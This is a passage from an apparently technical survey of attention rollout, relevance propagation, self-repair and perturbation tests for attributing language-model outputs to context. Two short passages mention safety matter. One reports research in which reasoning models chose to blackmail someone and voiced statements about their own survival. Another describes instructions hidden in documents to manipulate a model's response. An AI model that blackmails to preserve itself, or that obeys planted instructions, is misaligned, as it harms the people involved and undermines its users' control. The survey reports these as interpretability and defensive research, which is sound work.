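Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives the rollout, $R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$. To get the entry in row $t$ and column $i$, we multiply the weights along each path from token $i$ to position $t$, then add up these products over all such paths.

Consider three tokens and two layers. In layer 1, token 1 can attend only to itself, token 2 has weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and token 3 has weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Adding the identity and halving gives

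$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2, token 3 gives weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so its row of $A_2$ is $(0.05, 0.4, 0.55)$. Multiplying this row by $A_1$ gives token 3's rollout:

$$(0.05,\ 0.4,\ 0.55)\,A_1 = (0.265,\ 0.295,\ 0.44)$$

In layer 2, token 3 attends to token 2 eight times as much as to token 1, yet tokens 1 and 2 have nearly equal rollout scores. Token 1's score consists of 0.05 from token 3's direct attention in layer 2, 0.16 through token 2, which attended strongly to token 1 in layer 1, and 0.055 through token 3's own attention to token 1 in layer 1.

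Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicted whether the next verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. The rank correlation with these changes was 0.29 for the last layer's attention weights and 0.71 for rollout over all six layers. The first layer's weights alone reached 0.69, so rollout mainly improved on the weights of later layers, which mixing had made hard to interpret.

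Rollout uses only attention weights, so it leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks. It treats all heads in a layer as one and assumes that the residual stream and the attention output always contribute equally. It cannot represent a head that lowers a logit, and its scores do not depend on which output someone wants to explain. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what rollout computes, which may differ from how the model's internal vectors change.

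In models that generate text, tokens attend only backwards, so rollout favors the start of the text, as Abnar and Zuidema warned. Attention sinks make this bias much worse. If every position gives 60% of its attention to the first token in every layer, rollout assigns 30% of the remaining score to that token at each layer. After 16 layers, all the other tokens together have $0.7^{16}$, or 0.3%, of the score.

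Rollout has done poorly in tests on such models. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* compared several methods on 350 questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B. One test removed tokens in order of their scores and measured how much better the model preserved its original response when the lowest-scoring tokens were removed first. The advantage was 0.08 for rollout, about 0 for random scores, and 0.32 for a form of relevance propagation. *AtMan* (2023) reports another distortion in a model that also processes images, where rollout concentrated its scores on the last two image patches.

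### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation accounts for the parts that rollout leaves out. It distributes the model's output score backwards through the network, so that the relevance of all inputs adds up to that score. At a linear layer, each input receives a share proportional to its contribution. In a purely linear network, the method gives the same result as a leave-one-out test, which removes one input at a time.

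Attention also multiplies quantities computed from the input, such as weights and values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the difficulty this creates for assigning relevance, using the example $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$. A common rule splits relevance equally between two factors. If the product is grouped as $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12. If it is grouped as $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, they receive 12, 6 and 6. With either grouping, setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the product by 24. The relevance scores must add up to 24, so they can't match three separate effects of 24. In this example, they also depend on the grouping, which doesn't change the product.

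You et al. compared two versions of the method on BERT models that classify the sentiment of film reviews. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the attention weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. CP-LRP treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the values. The table gives each method's average correlation with leave-one-out results on two datasets, SST and IMDB, which has longer reviews. It also gives a removal gap, which measures how much better the prediction is preserved when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first than when the highest-scoring ones are.

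| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did, even though CP-LRP treats attention weights as fixed and real deletion changes them. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's larger error to its softmax rule, which uses the slope at the starting point to estimate the effect of a large change. Skipping that rule helped most in the middle and later layers. On IMDB, the two methods were almost equal, possibly because longer texts contain more tokens with overlapping information.

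Both versions had a larger removal gap than leave-one-out, and on IMDB the gap was twice as large. Leave-one-out measures each token with all the others present, which may not predict what happens when many tokens are missing. A method can therefore agree poorly with leave-one-out and still be useful for choosing a set of tokens to remove. The study used BERT and small test networks, so it doesn't show how large these errors are in models that generate text.

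### Self-repair

Rollout and relevance propagation describe a completed run. A deletion test runs the model again, and its later components may behave differently. Researchers first noticed this when they ablated heads, that is, replaced their outputs with zeros, averages or outputs from other texts. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, disabling the name movers led other heads, called backup name movers, to start copying the name.

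*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model that completed 1,209 factual statements. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most probable token, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

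In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, sometimes overcorrecting. Part of it came from the final normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head's output often reduces that length, so the normalization scales up the remaining contributions. As a rough guide, they estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect.

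A more recent explanation is that much of the repair comes from components that were already working against the removed one. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in the one or two neurons that mattered most to a model's true-or-false judgments. Of the 81 later components they tested across four models, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, whereas a backup that switches on should stay inactive until the signal falls below some level. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights, which opposed the signal less as it weakened. The finer tests of this straight-line relationship covered only signal strengths between the normal value and its opposite.

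The amount of repair also depends on the model. Gupta and colleagues removed heads that together contributed 0.5 logits to the correct name's lead. In Pythia-410M, the lead ended up 0.05 logits above its original value, but in Pythia-12B it fell by 0.38. The smaller model had more suppression to release. The larger model's losses grew when the researchers prevented selected heads from adjusting, which shows that it also compensated to some extent. All these measurements come from one task with sentences built from templates.

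Redundant components can look unimportant in tests that remove one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone. That ranking scored 0.60 at separating the eight known backup heads from the others, where 0.50 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Ranking the heads by how much their effect grew once the three main name movers were ablated raised the score to 0.94.

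If a name mover head is disabled, a backup head can still copy "Mary" from the text, but no head can copy "Mary" after the token itself is deleted. Backup heads therefore matter most in partial eviction, where some heads lose a token and others keep it. After a full deletion, the model has to recover the information from the rest of the context. Garg and Beck's small model often did this for number sequences, even though it wasn't trained on corrupted ones. When the remaining context is enough, the deleted token has low sensitivity, however much attention it receives when present.

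### Raising attention instead of deleting a token

A direct way to test whether attention matters is to change the weights themselves. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, did this for function tokens, by which they mean articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. They suspected that these tokens help carry information across a clause. Before the softmax, they added a bias $\delta$ to the match for every function token:

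$$\alpha'_{ti} \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}} + B_i\right)$$

Here $B_i$ is $\delta$ for function tokens and 0 for all others. They applied the same bias in every head and layer, with $\delta$ up to 2.

At the strongest setting, attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24%. This rise is surprisingly small, because a bias of 2 multiplies each function token's weight by about 7.4 before the weights are scaled to sum to 1. The baseline values also nearly match the average attention to all tokens at that distance, so the reported rise may be an average that includes other tokens.

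The table shows the effects on four models and the results of a separate retrieval test. Each retrieval trial contained four facts about made-up names, separated by encyclopedia text, and a cue for one of them. The score is how often the model ranked the correct name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

| Model | Runs with different random seeds | Effect of the bias | Fall in average attention from 5 to 80 tokens back | Retrieval score at 80 tokens |
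|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant effect | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant effect | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Harm of up to 5.0 points | – | – |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Gain of up to 2.8 points at short distances, harm of up to 1.5 at longer ones | 81.7% | 84.0% |

For OPT-1.3B, the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but largely does not control it. However, they report these effects in percentage points of "degradation", which they define as the fall in average attention with distance. They describe no separate measure of prediction quality for this experiment, so it is unclear what the results show about the models' output.

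They also conclude from the retrieval test that the fall in attention does not predict performance. Comparing the three models doesn't support this, because they rank in the same order on both measures, with OPT-1.3B keeping the most attention at a distance and retrieving the most names. That doesn't establish a connection either, since there are only three models and they differ in many other ways. The results within each model are better evidence for the conclusion. As the target moved from 10 to 80 tokens away, OPT-1.3B's score rose from 36% to 84% while its average attention at those distances fell by about 70%. However, moving the target also changed the spacing between the facts, which may account for some of the improvement.

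In another experiment, closer to deletion, they replaced function tokens with line breaks and measured the probability of a later word. At 16 of 21 distances in OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions did more harm than replacing the same number of random content words. The counts were 7 of 20 for GPT-2 and 0 of 21 for LLaMA-3.2-1B, although effect sizes varied by up to a factor of two between repeated runs. Prepositions therefore mattered in OPT-1.3B, even though extra attention to function tokens brought no overall gain.

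These two results are compatible because raising attention and deleting a token are different perturbations. In the notation of the deletion formula, raising a token's weight from $a$ to $a'$ changes the head output by $(a'-a)(v-o')$, whereas deletion changes it by $-a(v-o')$. A 20% rise in the weight moves the output a fifth as far as deletion, in the opposite direction. If a head already gives a name 90% of its attention, more attention can add little, but deleting the name may make the answer impossible. Deletion also removes all the information that later tokens would have taken from the name.

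The experiments used texts of up to 512 tokens and base models of at most 3.2 billion parameters, which have had no training to follow instructions. Dangal and Shakya treat the harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B as preliminary because it rests on two seeds. They confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, not at the 40 to 90 tokens where the lack of benefit matters most. They also warn that eviction based on attention scores may discard important tokens. Their bias experiment can't test this warning, because eviction reduces a token's weight to zero and the bias only raised it.

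## How perturbation tests are run and what distorts them

Researchers judge attention scores by checking them against perturbation tests. Most of these tests follow one of four procedures, which can give very different results for the same token. Each result can also partly reflect how the test alters the text rather than the loss of the token.

### Leave-one-out

A leave-one-out test scores each part of the context in turn:

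1. Split the context into sources, such as tokens, sentences or passages.
2. Run the model on the full context followed by its original response, and record the response's log-probability.
3. Delete one source, keep the response as it was, and record the log-probability again.
4. Subtract the new log-probability from the original one to get the source's score.
5. Restore the source and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next one.

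Because the response is fixed, the model processes its tokens in parallel, as it would a prompt, rather than generating them. The procedure involves no random sampling.

A tester can also score a single statement from the response by measuring its probability given the context and the response so far. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes a weakness of this approach. Suppose the context says a person was born in 1990, and the model repeats this and then writes that he is 34 years old. Deleting the source barely changes the probability of the statement about his age, because the model can still read the year in its own response.

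Deletion can also change the meaning of the remaining text. In one example, the first sentence places John in Boston, the second places Charlie in New York, and the third says that "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. If the tester deletes the sentence about Charlie, "he" then refers to John, and the deleted sentence's score includes the effect of a false statement about John.

### Sliding-window occlusion

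Occlusion is a form of replacement that overwrites part of the text with filler tokens. Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EPIKV*, used it to find out which parts of a model's reasoning an eviction method should keep. They started with mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model had answered correctly, and tested each one as follows:

1. Place a window of 32 tokens at the start of the reasoning.
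2. Overwrite the tokens in the window with filler.
3. Give the model the question and the altered reasoning, and let it write the answer again, always choosing the most probable token.
4. Label the window important if the answer changes.
5. Restore the text, move the window forward by 16 tokens, and repeat until the end of the reasoning.

Each token away from the ends falls into two windows and counts as important if either of them changes the answer.

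One problem asked how many positive whole-number divisors 196 has. Overwriting changed the answer for only 3 of the 62 windows. One covered the sentence in which the model settled on its method, and the other two covered the conclusion. Overwriting the factorization of 196 made no difference, presumably because the model could redo it or read the result later in the text.

Kolawole and Smith describe the label as "recoverability under occlusion" and consider this the quantity that eviction depends on, but the test only approximates eviction. It overwrites a passage after the model has finished reasoning, so later steps that relied on the passage are still in the text. If the model had lost the passage earlier, it would have had to write those steps without it. The test also makes the model process the later text again with the filler in place, whereas eviction leaves the later cache entries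 unchanged.

### Random subsets and a surrogate model

Leave-one-out needs a run for every source, and in one of the datasets that Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues used, the average article had 166 sentences. Their method, ContextCite, deletes many sources at once and works out the separate effects afterwards:

1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Make $n$ random versions of the context, keeping each source with a probability of 1/2. For each version, set $v_i = 1$ if source $i$ is present and $v_i = 0$ if it is absent.
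3. Run the model on each version and record the probability $p$ of the original response.
4. Convert each probability to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit and is therefore easier to predict with a linear formula.
5. Fit a constant $b$ and weights $w_i$ so that $b + \sum_i w_i v_i$ predicts the converted values.
6. Use $w_i$ as the score of source $i$.

The fitted formula is called a surrogate model because it stands in for further runs of the language model. ContextCite fits it with LASSO, which minimizes the squared errors plus a penalty proportional to $\sum_i |w_i|$. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. If $k$ of the $d$ sources matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly in proportion to $k \log d$, so a much longer context requires only a few more runs.

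In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. A surrogate fitted to 32 random versions of that context closely predicted the results for other versions. Two sentences accounted for most of the effect, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of their separate effects.

A leave-one-out score is a source's effect when all the other sources are present, while a ContextCite weight is its average effect when about half of them are missing. Kernel SHAP, an older method, fits the same kind of formula as ContextCite but gives extra weight to versions that keep almost all or almost none of the sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that weighting all versions equally identified more influential sentences, especially with few runs.

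### Two measures of quality

The top-$k$ log-probability drop and the linear datamodeling score can rate any set of scores $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_d$, including attention scores. In symbols, the top-$k$ drop is

$$\log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C_{-k})$$

where $R$ is the response, $C$ the context, and $C_{-k}$ the context without the $k$ sources that have the highest scores. No method can beat leave-one-out for $k = 1$, because leave-one-out finds the largest single drop by trying every source. For larger $k$ it has no such guarantee.

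For the linear datamodeling score, the tester makes a new set of random versions of the context, $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(m)}$, and records the probability $f(v^{(j)})$ of the response under each:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Big(\{f(v^{(j)})\}_j,\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_i \tau_i v_i^{(j)}\big\}_j\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation between these probabilities and the summed scores of the sources present. A value of 1 means the summed scores rank all the versions in the same order as the probabilities do, and 0 means the two rankings are uncorrelated. Doubling every score doesn't change $\rho$, so scores in different units can be compared.

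The relative sizes of the scores matter. Suppose three sources have true additive effects of 3, 2 and 2, and a method scores them 10, 1 and 1. The method has identified the most important source, so its top-1 drop is as large as possible. But it wrongly predicts that the first source alone supports the response better than the other two together, which lowers its linear datamodeling score. An attention score that gives one token far too much weight can fail in the same way.

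### Resampling a passage

The procedures so far keep either the response or the later reasoning as the model first wrote it. Resampling lets the model write a new continuation. Bogdan and colleagues used it to measure how a sentence of reasoning affects the final answer:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and record the answers.
2. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence, and again let the model finish 100 times.
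3. From the runs in step 2, discard those that begin with a sentence of similar meaning to the original.
4. Calculate the KL divergence between the remaining answers from step 2 and the answers from step 1.

A separate language model turns each sentence into a vector, and two sentences count as similar if the cosine between their vectors is at least the dataset's median. Without this filter, a sentence that the model being tested nearly always writes would look unimportant, because most runs from step 2 would contain it.

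After content is removed, the model can still express the same idea later in the continuation. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled again wherever removed content reappeared, and counted the attempts needed to keep it out. They then calculated the effect using only the continuations where it never returned.

The comparison used four reasoning models in a scenario where the models had chosen to blackmail someone. The original measure gave similar importance to all types of sentence. Under the stricter measure, which uses only continuations where the removed idea never returns, sentences that set out a plan had a larger effect. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four attempts to remove them and had almost no effect, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. However, selecting continuations this way could introduce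 a bias, because those where an idea never returns may also differ from the others in ways that affect the answer.

### What the filler adds

Kolawole and Smith's tokenizer had no dedicated filler token, so their software used the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text. To check whether this affected the results, they repeated the test on 29 of the same reasoning texts with three fillers that do not mark an ending.

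| Filler | Windows that changed the answer |
|---|---|
| End-of-sequence token | 17.6% |
| Padding token never used in training | 11.5% |
| One random token, repeated | 11.4% |
| A different random token at each position | 11.8% |

The three neutral fillers gave nearly the same result, so about a third of the apparent importance came from the end-of-sequence filler's stop signal. The evidence for a difference is moderate (29 texts, p-values from 0.023 to 0.052). The example about the divisors of 196 used the end-of-sequence filler, and two of its three important windows came just before the model wrote its answer. A stop signal might be especially disruptive there, so labeling those two windows as important deserves some caution.

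The filler also affected how strongly the labels correlated with changes in the model's residual stream, which Kolawole and Smith's eviction method uses to predict a token's importance. When they switched the filler to varied random tokens, the correlations kept the same signs but became two to four times weaker.

A neutral filler may still disturb the model, since a run of 32 random tokens is unusual text. The three fillers gave similar results, so the remaining 11.5% probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one of them, but all three could be disturbing the model in the same way.

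### Choosing a replacement value

Researchers face the same problem when they replace the output of an attention head. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm. It deletes the information the component carried, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The model may then process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. The end-of-sequence filler is a clear case of spoofing in a token test.

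To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(M(x, a),\, M(x))\big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's normal output for input $x$, $M(x,a)$ is its output when the component has the value $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between the two outputs. Because a constant doesn't depend on the input, setting $a$ to a constant removes all the information the component carried about $x$.

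Of all constant replacements, $a^*$ does the least damage on average. A random replacement chosen independently of the input is a mixture of constants, so it can't do less damage on average than $a^*$ either. Any extra damage from zeros, averages or values from random inputs must therefore come from spoofing.

Li and Janson tested heads and feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small on the task of completing sentences with the right name, such as "Mary". For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% as much damage as replacing the component's output with zeros, 17.7% as much as using values from random inputs, and 33.0% as much as using the average value. By this measure, spoofing caused most of the damage in the three standard tests.

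The method could in principle also provide a replacement for a token, because Li and Janson count a token's initial vector as a component. But the tester would first have to find the best constant, $a^*$, by gradient descent over many inputs, and even that constant may give the model some misleading information.

### Inputs unlike the training data

Every perturbation creates text that would rarely or never have appeared in the model's training data. *ICE*, by Basu and Chakraborty, shows how this can make a score look better than it is. If deleting almost any large part of a text ruins the output, deleting the tokens a method ranks highest will too, and the ranking will appear correct.

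For each text, the test compares the selected tokens with 50 random sets of the same size. In one example, a model gave a film review's correct label a probability of 0.78 for the full text, 0.72 for the selected words alone and 0.50 for an empty text. The selected words preserved $(0.72-0.50)/(0.78-0.50)$, or 79%, of the full text's effect on that probability. If 46 of the 50 random sets preserve less than that, the selected words have a win rate of 92%.

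Basu and Chakraborty also tested steps in the written reasoning of ten large models, measuring how much worse the output was without the supposedly important steps. The usual raw score and the win rate led to different conclusions in 53 of 120 cases, and the raw score was more favorable in 49 of them. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, for example, the raw score was 0.86, but the win rate was only 20%.

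The amount of remaining text also affects the results. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) tested attention on long film reviews by keeping only the top fifth of the tokens. Most models had higher win rates when tokens from other reviews filled the gaps than when the gaps were closed (91.8% versus 71.3% for Llama-3.2). A likely reason is that closing the gaps leaves a short, broken fragment. On short texts, closing the gaps usually gave the higher win rate. The paper therefore recommends comparing methods only under identical perturbations.

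Unfamiliar text can also make an effect look too small. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by hand, or copied from other models or contexts, changed the blackmail rate very little. When they resampled until the model itself produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. The model often ignored the foreign sentences or soon wrote something that overrode them. They had no visible effect on the surrounding reasoning about a quarter of the time, compared with 11% for the model's own sentences.

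*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a strict solution, which is to call a set of scores faithful only if they predict the effects of perturbations included in the model's training, such as masked tokens. Ordinary tests on ordinary models don't meet this condition. A tester could first fine-tune the model on perturbed text, but Basu and Chakraborty note that the results would then describe the fine-tuned model rather than the one in use.

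When a perturbation test is meant to find which sentence supplied a fact, the effect of unfamiliar input is an error to be excluded where possible. The effect belongs in the measurement if the test is used to plan token eviction, because the model will have to work with the damaged context.

### Sampling noise

Computing the log-probability of a fixed response involves no sampling, but tests that let the model write freely often do. If a model gives a certain answer about half the time, the share of that answer in 100 runs has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The difference between two such shares has a standard error of about 7 points, so perturbing a sentence must change the share by around 14 points to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

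Noise also inflates the KL divergence calculated from answer counts. Two sets of 100 runs from the same distribution will almost never have identical counts, so the divergence between them is nearly always positive. It averages about 0.01 with two equally likely answers and about 0.05 with six. A ranking of sentences by very small divergences may therefore be mostly noise.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, avoid counting by using the probabilities that the model assigns to whole responses. They sample $n$ responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$ to the original prompt $x$ and compare their log-probabilities with those under the perturbed prompt $x'$:

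$$\hat d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big[\log p(r_j \mid x) - \log p(r_j \mid x')\big]$$

The average approaches the true KL divergence as $n$ grows. It is not biased upwards, but with few samples it can even be negative.

Kolawole and Smith had the model always choose the most probable token instead of sampling, so their labels are reproducible on the same system. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks and therefore the text that follows. On the same 100 problems, an early version of their eviction method solved 68 with one combination of software and hardware and 74 with another. A window that changes the answer on one system may therefore leave it unchanged on another.

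### Redundancy and other interactions

Suppose two sentences in the context state the same fact, and the model needs only one of them to answer. A leave-one-out test gives both a score of zero because deleting either one has no effect, even though deleting both ruins the answer. If the model instead needs two different facts, deleting either one hurts the answer as much as deleting both, so the leave-one-out scores add up to twice the joint effect.

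ContextCite handles these cases differently. In every case in the table, deleting both sentences lowers the converted probability by 4. The surrogate weights come from an exact least-squares fit over all four combinations of keeping or deleting the two sentences, without the LASSO penalty.

| How the sentences work together | Leave-one-out score of each | Effect of deleting both | Surrogate weight of each |
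|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Their effects add up | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both are necessary | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The surrogate gives weight to the copies because some random versions of the context lack both. But the weights are the same in all three cases, so we can't use them to tell whether the model can do without one of the sentences. The errors of the fit give some indication, since only the additive case has none. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest testing the surrogate on a few random versions that were not used to fit it.

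More copies make the surrogate less reliable. With five copies, each weight falls to 0.25, and on average only one random version in 32 lacks all five. A test with 32 runs might easily include no such version, and the fact would then appear to have no effect.

Testing every pair of sources would reveal interactions between two of them, but a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, and these tests would still miss a fact that appears in three places. Self-repair inside the model can also hide the effect of a single deletion.

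Natural prompts seem to contain a lot of redundancy. Melamed and colleagues searched for garbled prompts that produced nearly the same responses as natural ones, then replaced single tokens in both with a marker for an unknown token. The replacements generally changed the responses to the garbled prompts more than the responses to the natural ones, although many tokens in the garbled prompts looked meaningless.

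*CUE-R* (2026) found that supporting passages can interact strongly in systems that retrieve passages to answer questions. Removing two together did far more harm than removing either one. Repeated facts can also bias the datasets used to evaluate attribution. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examined a benchmark that masks parts of a page one at a time to identify the evidence for an answer, and filters out ambiguous cases. The benchmark kept 78 of 115 questions whose evidence appeared only once, but just 11 of 30 whose evidence had a copy. A method can therefore do well on such a benchmark with little testing on the cases that single deletions handle worst.

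Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, directly measured how well the effects of replacing single tokens add up. For each token in the written solutions to 200 mathematics problems, they used gradients to estimate how much training on it would help the model on a separate validation set. They then replaced prompt tokens one at a time and recorded how each estimate changed. For a random set of prompt tokens, they compared the sum of these changes with the change from replacing the whole set at once.

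| Prompt tokens replaced together | Normalized error | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.213 | 0.906 | 0.795 | 0.820 |
| 32 | 0.619 | 0.525 | 0.481 | 0.601 |
| 90% of the prompt | 0.711 | 0.458 | 0.432 | 0.550 |

The normalized error is the total difference between the sums and the joint effects, divided by their combined size, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the sums were all too large or all too small by the same factor, an error of 0.213 would correspond to a factor of about 1.5, and 0.619 to a factor of about 4. The last column shows the overlap between the top quarters of solution tokens as ranked by each method. Random rankings would overlap by about 0.25.

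Single effects thus become a poor guide to the size of a joint effect, though they still contain some information about which solution tokens are most affected. The bottom row is closest to the scale of most eviction. The exact figures may not carry over, because Wu and colleagues measured an effect on training rather than on the model's output. They also ranked solution tokens, while eviction requires ranking context tokens.

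### What a test can serve as ground truth for

A perturbation test accurately measures only how a particular output changes after a particular alteration. Researchers can check the test by planting a known cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in documents to manipulate a model's response, then used ContextCite to find the sentence responsible. The planted text had the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks of one type on Llama-3-8B. For hand-written attacks on a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, it had the highest score 90% of the time.

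ContextCite seemed to fail in one case, where researchers had inserted text into an article about a town in New York State to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize it. The model refused, but ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. The model also refused without the inserted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause. These attacks are a favorable case for perturbation tests, though, because a planted instruction usually appears only once.

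Deletion is much less useful for finding where the model got a fact. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion could distinguish claims the model took from the context from those it had memorized in training. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, leave-one-out scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.507 on one of them. If the model can also get a fact from its memory or another passage, deleting the passage it used changes little.

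A deletion test also can't show whether a source supports a claim. If the model misreads a sentence and so makes a false statement, deleting the sentence has a large effect even though it doesn't support the statement. Human judgments can't replace the test either. Basu and Chakraborty compared attribution scores with words people had marked as important. A score's agreement with the marked words had no detectable correlation with its win rate, although with about 400 examples per model they could have missed a weak one.

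The appropriate reference for eviction is a test that removes the whole set of tokens when the real system would, and then lets the model continue. Labels from single deletions or occlusion only approximate this test, and they limit how well any attention score can appear to perform. If a third of the important windows were labeled important because of the filler, even a score that perfectly identified the tokens the model needs would disagree with many of the labels.

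## How well attention agrees with measured sensitivity

Three 2019 papers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They tested text classifiers that work quite differently from current language models, but researchers still use their methods and repeat their objections.

### Leaving out one word at a time

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) used ten datasets to compare attention with the effect of deleting words. Most tasks involved classifying a text, such as a film review or a hospital discharge summary. In their main design, a recurrent network processes the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

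The study measured how much the output probabilities changed when each word in a text was deleted in turn. It compared these changes with the attention weights using Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, a value of 0.3 means the rankings agree on 65% of pairs. The study also compared attention with gradients, which estimate how strongly the output responds to a very small change in a word's input.

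The table gives the average $\tau$ between attention and each measure on five of the datasets. Where there are two values, each is for texts that the model put in a different class.

| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Leave-one-out, recurrent network | Gradient, recurrent network | Gradient, words processed separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 19 | 0.34, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.38 | 0.69, 0.69 |
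| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 115 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| Anemia (hospital records) | 2,188 | 0.42, 0.44 | 0.42, 0.43 | 0.81, 0.81 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 761 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

The agreement was positive but weak with the recurrent network, and much stronger with a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer. The correlation with leave-one-out was also higher for the simpler network, by about 0.375 on average. Jain and Wallace suspect the difference arises because a recurrent network can spread information about one word over the vectors of all the others, so a large weight on a word's vector may have little to do with the word itself.

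As they acknowledge, Kendall's $\tau$ has the weakness of counting all pairs of words equally, although most words in a long text hardly affect the prediction. If 5 words out of 1,000 determine the prediction, and attention puts those five at the top in the right order but ranks the other 995 randomly, $\tau$ is only about 0.01.

Jain and Wallace respond that this noise should also reduce the agreement between leave-one-out and gradients, yet that agreement was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between leave-one-out and attention. This answers the objection only partly, because leave-one-out and gradients both measure how the output responds to a word, so they may order the unimportant words similarly even if attention does not. Jain and Wallace accept that attention might still identify the most important words.

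### Removing items from the top of the ranking

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the top of the ranking directly. They trained classifiers on four datasets with five or ten classes each, some with attention over words and others over sentences. To remove an item, they set its weight in the last attention layer to zero and scaled up the remaining weights to sum to 1. The deletion formula describes this same change, so any information from the removed item that is already in the other vectors stays there.

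The first test compared the effect of removing the item with the largest attention weight with that of removing a random item. Removing the item with the largest weight nearly always had the larger effect, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were nearly equal. But the difference in effect was often close to zero, even when the weights differed by as much as 0.4. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. One likely reason is that documents repeat information. For example, a question about sports may mention sports in several sentences.

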